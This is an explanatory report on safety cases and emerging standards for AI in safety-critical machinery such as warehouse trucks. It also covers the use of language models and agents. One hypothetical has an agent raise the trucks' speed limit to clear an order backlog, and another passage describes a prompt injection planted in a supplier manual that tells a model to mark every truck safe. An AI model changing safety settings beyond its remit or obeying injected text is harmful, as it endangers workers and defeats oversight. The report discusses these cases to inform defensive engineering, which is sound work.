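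Another objection is that nobody can calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the truck's four sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, they can be only 81% sure that all four are true. For a safety case with 150 parts at 99% each, the figure falls to 22%. The 22% figure is probably too pessimistic, since an error in one test manager's CV wouldn't necessarily make a car dangerous. But there is no formula for deciding which parts matter, or whether a good CV justifies 99% confidence or 90%.

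Assurance 2.0 aims for a state in which no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This is sensible, but whether a case has reached that state is still a matter of judgement. A more modest approach is to give numbers only for what has been counted. The truck's 6,000 test hours support a number, but the safety case should be explicit that no number can be based on the belief that the test figures resemble real workers.

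Safety cases also depend on assessors who can find the mistakes in them. Lee and colleagues observe that teams without formal safety-case experience often have to do this work for AI. The formulas in the AMLAS-RL paper, for example, appear to swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that only the printed formulas are wrong, but a reader without training in this notation would probably not notice the error.

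Templates show inexperienced teams what a complete argument looks like. Lee and colleagues also propose software that would check safety cases for completeness and consistency, but a completeness check could confirm that a formula is present without detecting that it is wrong. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. The need for skilled readers may grow as language models make long safety arguments easier to write.

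### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Paterson and colleagues report that regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require them. This shows that regulators find safety cases useful, but these industries also have strict inspections and trained staff, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the safety case.

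Most of the evidence for AMLAS shows that people can use it. Besides the emergency-braking system, teams have applied it to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. In the sepsis project, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe before they could write any requirements, then built those limits into the software's training. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how well AMLAS works. They judge it by whether it produces a clear safety case, which is easier to achieve than a safer product.

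The process has also found problems in a few cases. An AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis went through AMLAS and then into clinical trials and use, which showed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team re-examined the original hazard analysis, which had missed this. With AMLAS-RL, the extra tests near the obstacle found failures that the developers' own tests had missed. Neither example includes a comparison with a team that built the same system without a safety case, so it is unclear how many of these problems ordinary testing and monitoring would have found anyway.

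## Does the guidance cover large language models and AI agents?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is software, often built around such a model, that can also act, for example by sending commands to other programs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by its role and by how well existing methods cover it, so its classification applies to these systems too. But most of the detailed advice in the documents is written for components built for one task, and large language models are general-purpose.

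### Three uses of a language model

| Use | Example | Usage level in TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A model looks at the camera image and decides whether the truck must stop | A1 |
| Advising an operator | A model reads fault reports and tells a technician which truck to inspect | A2 if the advice is part of the safety-related system, otherwise usually C |
| Helping engineers | A model writes code or tests for the brake controller | B1 |

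A general-purpose model is probably Class III at present, at least if nothing else checks its output. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for Class III at any of these levels. Read strictly, it offers no more support for the engineers' coding tool than for a language model that triggers the truck's stop. But the tool is much easier to justify, because engineers can check the code it writes before anyone installs it. Those checks could count as the additional methods that Class II requires.

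The scale is a poor fit for models that write safety arguments, because such a model doesn't change the truck itself, but a bad argument can get a dangerous truck approved.

### Safety decisions and agents

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. This is because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies. NASA's software handbook, which also covers agents, is less restrictive. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls.

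Delay would also be a problem. If a model in a remote data centre took two seconds to answer, the truck would travel three metres before it began to brake.

An agent can affect safety without being part of a safety function. Suppose warehouse staff ask an agent to clear a backlog of orders, and it raises the trucks' speed limit from 1.5 to 3 metres a second. With a deceleration of 1 m/s², the braking distance rises from about 1.1 metres to 4.5. If the laser scanner detects obstacles only up to three metres ahead, it can no longer prevent every collision, even though the scanner and brakes are unchanged. The manufacturer therefore has to restrict which settings the agent can change, as well as keep it out of the stop function. CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

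### Advice to operators

According to CISA, companies typically use language models in their business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. Such a design would support a claim that the AI cannot affect the safety function directly, but the AI's advice still reaches the technician. If the technician inspects fewer brakes because of that advice, the model belongs at level C, or at A2 if safety depends on the advice.

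CISA gives a hypothetical example of AI that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. The only risk it lists is that a wrong prediction could lead to early replacement of equipment. For the truck's brakes, replacing a part too late matters more, because a worn part would stay in use.

False warnings can be dangerous too. Suppose five of 1,000 trucks have bad brakes, and the model flags four of those and 2% of the sound trucks. The technician gets about 24 warnings, about 20 of them false, and may start ignoring them all. CISA therefore wants operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

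### Which assumptions fail?

The existing documents mostly assume a bounded task, such as detecting people. Developers can state what a person detector must do and count its misses. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which can attempt almost anything. Developers can restrict the model's output, for example by accepting only "inspect now", "inspect this week" or "no action". This makes errors easier to count, but the model can still choose the wrong answer.

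The operational design domain is also harder to define. Developers can list the lighting, distances and postures for a camera, but they cannot easily list every way a driver might describe soft brakes in a fault report. Text can also contain instructions that the model wrongly follows, an attack called prompt injection. For example, someone could insert a line in a supplier's manual instructing the model to mark every truck as safe. Ordinary tests of the model's knowledge of brakes would not reveal this weakness.

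The truck's manufacturer usually has no control over the training data, so it cannot follow the data life cycle in PAS 8800 or use QUAIDAL to check pictures it never collected. It may not know whether its test questions were in the training data. Extra training on the manufacturer's own reports would give it control over only that small part of the data.

Finally, a supplier may change the model after release. TR 5469 allows only offline learning at levels A1 to C. A manufacturer that tests an online service may find that it runs a different version a month later. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because developers usually build some randomness into it. An agent that saves notes can change its behaviour without its weights changing.

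This last assumption is the easiest to restore, because the manufacturer can run its own fixed copy of the model, remove the randomness and clear the agent's notes between tasks. The manufacturer would still need a bounded task and a way to test the model across realistic inputs.

### Code written by language models

In its nuclear study, Adelard expects bought-in products to contain more and more code written by language models, and is particularly concerned about the use of these models to write and test software. An operator could therefore install such code without choosing to use AI.

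Code written by a model is conventional software, so engineers can check a brake controller produced this way as they would any other. But the evidence about how its developers worked is weaker if nobody understood the code before approving it.

Using the same model to write the code and the tests can hide a mistake. Suppose the brakes must engage within 100 milliseconds of a stop signal, but the model writes both the code and the test to count from when the controller reads the signal. The brakes may then engage 130 milliseconds after the signal and still pass the test. Using a second model to write the tests may not help much. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

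Tool-qualification rules, such as DO-330 in aviation, address part of the problem. Tan explains that the rigour of qualification depends on how the tool could affect development and how critical the resulting software is. Unlike a compiler with a fixed version and a defined job, a language model is poorly suited to qualification because its task is open-ended and each new version would need fresh evidence. Independent checks of the code are usually more practical, and EASA would accept a tool without formal qualification if engineers fully verify its output.

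These rules help the truck's manufacturer only if its suppliers follow them. If a sensor has ten years of good service and its supplier then uses AI to rewrite its software, the service record applies mostly to the old software, even if the model number stays the same. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and how AI is embedded in their products. Buyers should also ask about AI-written code, because a list of software components does not usually show how the code was written.

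### Can language models write safety arguments?

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. That count comes from their own slides, although Adelard's summary gives it as at least 42. Seven works proposed using language models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to turn arguments into formal notation. Twelve cited better results than people achieve alone as a hoped-for benefit, and six cited saving money.

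Only eight works described a study of whether the method worked. Some studies asked a model questions about notation, such as what elements a safety-case diagram contains. Others compared a model's output with human work. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and its output fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified.

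Graydon and Lehman concluded that these studies had not shown the models to be effective. The quiz answers are in online manuals, and the example arguments may have been in the models' training data. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of the material in a real safety case. These flaws don't show that language models are bad at the task, and today's models are much more capable than those studied. But a better score on the same examples would have the same weaknesses. A convincing test would use unpublished arguments with known flaws and compare engineers working with and without a model.

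There is a reasonable case for using language models to review safety arguments. According to slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2025), these arguments can be large, informal and error-prone, and language models can analyse them cheaply. Suppose an argument has ten flaws, of which an engineer finds six and a model finds seven. If they search independently, they should find about 8.8 between them on average. If the engineer only reads the model's list, the engineer finds at most seven, and fewer if they wrongly dismiss some.

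Graydon and Lehman therefore want experiments on how people perform when supervising a model. They also suggest comparing the model with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters. Bloomfield (2025) asks in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* whether people produce good safety cases because of the struggle or despite it. If engineers discover what they have overlooked by writing the argument, a model that writes it for them could remove much of the benefit.

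### A framework for deciding where AI may take part

Tan's October 2026 framework divides engineering work into units small enough to have one acceptance rule each. For each unit, engineers record the requirement, the role of AI, the evidence they need and what happens if the AI's output fails the check. There are five arrangements:

- a fixed automatic check decides whether to accept the AI's output
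- a statistical test, calibrated on similar past cases, decides
- an authorised person decides, either by judging an AI draft or by using AI advice
- an established conventional tool does the work
- people work without AI.

Tan also calculates when a check on AI output is enough to match the existing process:

improvement in the share of correct results ≥ P(E) × (q − η − γ)

P(E) is the share of AI outputs that pass the check, and q is how often the existing process would get those cases wrong. Of the outputs that pass, η is the share that break the written rule, and γ is the share that satisfy the rule but not the real requirement.

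Suppose a model drafts inspection summaries and 80% pass the check. If q is 3% and η and γ are 1% each, at least eight more summaries in 1,000 will be correct than without AI. But if the check mostly passes easy cases that people get wrong only 1% of the time, up to eight fewer could be correct. The formula also assumes that rejected cases turn out as well as they would have without AI, which may not be true if an engineer has already seen a misleading draft.

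Tan tried the framework on the design analysis of a segment of an aircraft wing spar. Of the 17 units of work, a conventional tool handled six, a person made the decision in ten, and an automatic checker decided one. In that last unit, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry. The checker had already given the right answer in 32 trial cases, including deliberately altered designs. The model's first attempt passed all 23 checks. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program instead.

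The stress analysis shows why it helps to fix the rules in advance. The calculated stress in one part of the spar was 246.5 megapascals, well below the limit of 469, but a coarser version of the calculation had given only 182.6. The difference was 25.9% of the newer figure, and the rule allowed 5%, so the result did not pass and went to an engineer for judgement. The rule covered a misleading peak at the fixed end of the spar but not at the loaded end. Tan recorded this gap and did not change the rule after seeing the result.

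The trial shows that engineers can apply the framework, but one successful program is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. Tan ran the study and made the human decisions, with no independent assessor and no comparison with ordinary engineering work. The trial did not use the statistical test, which needs many similar cases. The framework also covers each unit separately and does not show that the complete workflow, or the wing, is safe.

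### Standards in preparation

CISA notes that current AI standards are aimed mainly at office and business computing. The main planned document on generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, has a similar emphasis. It is titled *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* and was a committee draft on 8 May 2026.

An early outline from ISO lists eight objectives, including accuracy, privacy, fairness, security and human control. It covers harm to people, for example from a model that encourages self-harm or helps somebody make a weapon. It also mentions models that escape human control, which is relevant to agents. But none of its objectives concerns functional safety, and TR 5469 appears only in the bibliography. The later draft may have changed this.

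Another project, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, covers how to measure the quality of a model's output. These measurements could help the truck's manufacturer assess a model that reads fault reports, but the published scope does not connect them to injuries. BSI also lists ISO/IEC TS 25570, on assessing the reliability of AI systems. Drafting is due to begin on 27 October 2026.

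TS 22440 is the planned document that deals most directly with physical safety, and it could apply to language models used in safety functions and as engineering tools. The public descriptions do not explain how a manufacturer should test a general-purpose model or control changes the supplier makes to it.

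## Why are mature standards still lacking?

ISO and IEC experts have worked on AI in safety functions since at least April 2021, but no finished standard contains an accepted way to show that the truck's network is safe enough. Engineers may not know enough to write such a standard, the process may be too slow, AI and safety specialists may understand risk differently, and the experts may lack time, money and data. Each of these explains part of the delay, but engineers' lack of knowledge probably explains the most.

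### Missing knowledge

A standard normally codifies practice that engineers already agree on. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 refers to a "robust body of knowledge" on avoiding systematic failures in conventional software, but engineers have no agreed way to specify what a learned component should do or to measure how often it fails.

The same text defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. A committee limiting how many people a truck may fail to detect would therefore start with what good trucks already achieve. But it could not compare the manufacturers' figures without an agreed test.

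Training adds another difficulty, because the same process can produce networks that do equally well in tests but behave differently in use. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, a post to a system safety mailing list, mentions research by a Google team which found that most deep neural networks are "highly underspecified" in this way. Two versions of the truck's network might each miss one person in 10,000 on the test pictures, but only one of them might reliably detect somebody kneeling. A standard could prescribe the data, the training method and the test, and still leave that difference to chance.

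The committees' own plans also show gaps. In *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, Filip (2024), who leads SC 42's group on trustworthiness, reported that the group had yet to cover topics including safety in general, and noted a need for standards with verifiable requirements. In the car industry, work on a technical report about how to measure AI safety began only on 2 June 2026, according to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), a project page from DIN, Germany's national standards body. That was about 18 months after ISO published PAS 8800.

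Nobody could directly measure the failure rate of conventional software when the IEC published IEC 61508, so the standard recommends development techniques according to the level of safety required. Gaps in knowledge explain why no standard limits how often a network may fail to recognise people, but not why there are still no agreed requirements for easier cases, such as a network that only calculates braking distance.

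### A slow process

The table shows how long the two main documents have taken, and when people involved in the work or following it expected publication.

| Date | Event | Publication expected at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Ladkin criticises the approach of the TR 5469 drafters | Not known |
| March 2022 | The drafters have not reached final agreement | Mid-2022, according to KAN |
| June 2022 | National committees receive a draft for comment | Not known |
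| November 2022 | Egawa and Mariani present a later draft | Summer 2023 |
| April to July 2023 | SC 42 and SC 65A agree to form a joint group, which now writes TS 22440 | Not known |
| 8 January 2024 | ISO and IEC publish TR 5469 | |
| April 2024 | SC 42 splits TS 22440 into three parts | 1 April 2026 |
| September 2025 | SC 42 plans the remaining ballots on TS 22440 | Within 36 months |
| 11 April 2026 | Comments close on the committee draft of Part 3 | Not known |

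TR 5469 took at least 33 months, although a technical report needs only a simple majority, so the voting rules explain little of the delay. In March 2022, Ladkin remarked in *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems* that the subject had turned out to be "a little more complicated than people thought".

Procedure matters more for TS 22440, on which SC 42, SC 65A and the European committee JTC 21 will vote jointly. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) allowed a year from committee draft to publication. But the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed ten days after the scheduled publication date, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026). If the remaining stages take about a year, Part 3 will appear in the first half of 2027.

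AI developers work much faster than standards committees. Egawa and Mariani presented their draft on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. YOLO, a widely used family of networks that detect people and objects in images, is a closer comparison for the truck. Various groups released versions 6 to 12 between June 2022 and February 2025, about one every five months. In the same period, TR 5469 went from a draft for comment to publication. At the end of that period, the planned date for a committee draft of TS 22440 was still in the future.

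This difference in speed is a serious problem for a standard that lists suitable network designs or training techniques. It matters much less for a requirement that the truck stop before touching a test figure, because the same test would work for every version of YOLO.

JTC 21 is trying to work faster. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee's new calendar strictly limits the time for resolving comments. Deadlines can end long arguments about wording, but they don't help when nobody has developed the necessary test method.

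### Two definitions of risk

AI management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be positive, while safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. TR 5469 accepts both definitions as valid for AI but uses only the safety definition from clause 5 onwards.

The choice can change what a requirement means. Suppose a draft standard requires the manufacturer to "reduce risk to an acceptable level". Suppose also that the truck fails to stop for somebody once in 10,000 hours, and that one in fifty of these failures kills someone. If the company expects a death to cost it £2 million, the hazard costs it an average of £4 an hour. A manager might accept that for a truck that saves £15 an hour in wages.

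A safety engineer would start with the risk to the individual worker. For somebody who spends 1,000 hours a year near the truck, the risk of death is one in 500 a year, which is twice the UK's maximum tolerable risk for workers in large industrial plants. The manager and the engineer could both claim to have followed the sentence, but they would reach opposite decisions about the truck. As evidence, the manager might show an assessor a risk register approved by a director, while the engineer might show an estimated rate of dangerous failures.

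A committee can solve this problem by choosing one definition, as the TR 5469 drafters did. Differences in expertise are harder to resolve. Ladkin was not convinced that many of the drafters understood AI. Kindermann, who is head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and is involved in the standards work, has the opposite concern. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he describes people who put data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wants them to manage requirements and versions, and to prove that their concept is valid. He also finds it interesting that committees are standardising AI safety while people still debate what AI is.

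Security specialists bring a third point of view, and TS 22440 is also meant to consider how security threats affect safety. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, notes that technical Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In one of Zhao's examples, a self-driving car is said to be protected against every identified hazard, but an attacker could install a false software update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. Reviewers who think only of safety might ask for a better hazard analysis and forget to ask how the car checks its updates. Zhao gives no figures for how often such misunderstandings happen.

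Differences in definitions probably slow drafting and make documents less clear. But a committee that agreed on every definition would still need a way to measure how often a neural network fails to detect people.

### Time, money and failure data

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who draft their standards. Employers usually cover the cost, which is easier for a large company than for a small one, a university or a trade union. The workload of their joint AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has also grown faster than attendance at its main meetings, according to its *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024) and *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

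| | October 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating countries | 60 | 75 |
| Active projects | 39 | 61 |
| Published documents | 20 | 40 |
| People at a plenary meeting | About 250 | About 250 |

Attendance at meetings fell from about six people per active project to four. This is a rough measure, because SC 42 has more than 800 experts and much of their work happens in online calls. Filip's group alone held 41 calls between April and October 2024. SC 42 has asked its members about "call fatigue" and overlapping meetings.

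In the year to September 2025, SC 42 added 17 projects and published eight documents. At that rate of publication, the 61 active projects would take more than seven years to finish, even if nobody proposed another. Filip also reported that a project on the robustness of neural networks had cancelled two meetings for lack of contributions. This could mean that the experts were too busy or that they did not know what to write.

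Companies have a reason to help develop standards. The original proposal for TS 22440, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, states that gaps in existing standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI. But a truck manufacturer benefits from a good standard even if its competitors do all the work. If it takes part, it has an incentive to support requirements that its own trucks already meet.

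Companies have little reason to share their failures. A manufacturer that publishes pictures of people its network failed to detect gives useful data to competitors and evidence to lawyers. Suppose ten manufacturers each record two such cases a year. Each might dismiss its own two as bad luck, but if they pooled all 20, they might find that 12 of the people were kneeling. A standards committee could then require tests with kneeling figures.

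Details of failures often become public only after a serious accident. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes how one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car sensed her, but its software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds. Other developers could use this finding to check whether their own software makes the same mistake. US investigators also found that Uber's 40 test vehicles had been in 37 incidents in the previous 18 months. Reports of those incidents might have been just as useful, and could have been published before the fatal crash.

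### Germany's 2022 roadmap

In December 2022, DIN and DKE, Germany's general and electrical standards bodies, published the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*. More than 570 experts, many of them volunteers, helped identify 116 needs for standards and other documents. The roadmap's six main recommendations can be compared with what came later.

| Recommendation in 2022 | Later work |
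|---|---|
| A certification programme for trustworthy AI systems | Requirements for bodies that certify AI management (2025); a framework for assessing AI systems was still in progress in September 2025 |
| Data infrastructure and standards for data quality | International standards on measuring data quality (2024) and governing it (2025) |
| Consideration of people at every stage of an AI system's life | Guidance on human oversight was being drafted in October 2024 |
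| Specifications for assessing medical AI that continues to learn | SC 42 lists a document on testing continually learning systems under plans for five or more years ahead |
| Best practice and assurance for AI in mobility | PAS 8800 (2024) and TS 5083 (2025); work on methods and metrics began in June 2026 |
| Data standards and modelling techniques for efficient, sustainable AI | A technical report on environmental sustainability (2025) |

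The framework for assessing AI systems comes from a joint group that SC 42 approved (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). In the car industry, ISO has moved the planned Part 2 of the 8800 series from a proposal to a registered project.

Documents on management, data and processes have mostly appeared before documents on testing what a system has learned. Missing knowledge about how to do that testing explains this order better than slow procedures or a shortage of volunteers alone, which should delay both kinds about equally. Incentives may also play a part, because a company can more easily accept a requirement to keep records than a limit on how many people its product may fail to detect.

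### How software entered safety standards

Safety engineers faced a similar problem when programmable electronics became common. TR 5469 explains that when safety functions used only hardware, engineers concentrated on random failures. They turned their attention to systematic failures when software was introduced, and these required different methods.

Individual industries acted first. RTCA published DO-178, its first standard for aircraft software, in 1982. IEC followed in 1986 with a standard for software in nuclear safety systems, and HSE published guidelines for programmable electronic systems in 1987. An IEC group began considering a general standard in 1985, but the first parts of that standard, IEC 61508, appeared only in 1998.

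The present delay is not unusual. The earliest known work on TR 5469 dates from less than six years ago, and even if TS 22440 takes until 2028, the total will be about seven years. IEC 61508 took 13, although a full standard is a more demanding goal than a technical specification. The order is also similar, because the car industry now has a document with general requirements for AI safety while the cross-industry one is still in preparation.

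Even a normal delay in developing standards can lead to deaths. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died, partly because of software errors.

Standards for AI may take longer to develop than those for software did, even if the committees are just as efficient. In 1985, programmers already used written specifications, code reviews and systematic tests, so the software committee could turn existing methods into requirements. The drafters of TS 22440 have fewer proven methods to start from, and the technology changes more often.

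### Should standards come early?

Some experts worry that early standards will entrench bad methods. Ladkin points out that courts and other outside organisations treat IEC documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, even when they contain no requirements. A mistake in a technical report could therefore help a manufacturer defend an unsafe truck in court.

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 already contains such a mistake. It describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. That description does not fit adaptive control, in which a network sends commands to a machine and the machine's response affects what the network does next. NASA has flown aircraft with such controls. The criticism is limited, since TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example and its description fits the truck's network reasonably well.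 But an assessor who applied the description to one of the NASA aircraft could overlook the feedback.

The technology classes in TR 5469 are better evidence that early ideas are hard to remove. They remained after Steimers and Bömer criticised the draft, and the draft scope of IEC 61508-1 that BSI published now relies on them. However, PAS 8800 does not use them, so a later committee can still reject an earlier idea.

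Expert opinion can also change quickly. In June 2022, Ladkin reported that senior people in AI thought it quite possible that deep learning "does not work". A standard based on that view would now be outdated.

Supporters of early standards reply that products are already on the market or close to it. In March 2025, the UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles. The group was due to report by June 2026 but has asked for another year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. Their proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that manufacturers already present vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and the authorities who approve them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how developers built them. Each developer can then set its own limit, and the authority has little to compare it with.

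Waiting can also lead to deaths if AI would have prevented accidents. Kindermann says that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he took the risk, but he thinks he may one day have to explain why he did not use it.

The best argument for delaying a shared standard is that a bad one can spread the same mistake to every product. If ten truck manufacturers design their own tests, some will probably think to include people lying on the floor. If all ten use an official test with only standing figures, they may all miss the problem and still have their trucks certified. Even without a standard, manufacturers have a legal duty to reduce risk and may have to defend a safety case.

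The best argument for publishing standards before a method is proven is that standards improve through use. Waiting delays the experience that committees need to prove a method. RTCA revised DO-178 in 1985 and again in 1992, after manufacturers had worked with the earlier versions. SC 42 similarly plans to start discussing a second edition of TS 22440 once it has published the first, and may turn the series into a full International Standard.

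Both replies are convincing, but they apply to different requirements. Manufacturers could be required to record each version of the network, keep test pictures separate from training pictures and report every missed person. Such a rule seems unlikely to lock in a bad method, and it would produce some of the missing failure data. An official test for detecting people is riskier, because manufacturers would train their networks to pass it. If the committee left kneeling workers out of the test, it might not discover the omission until a truck hit one.
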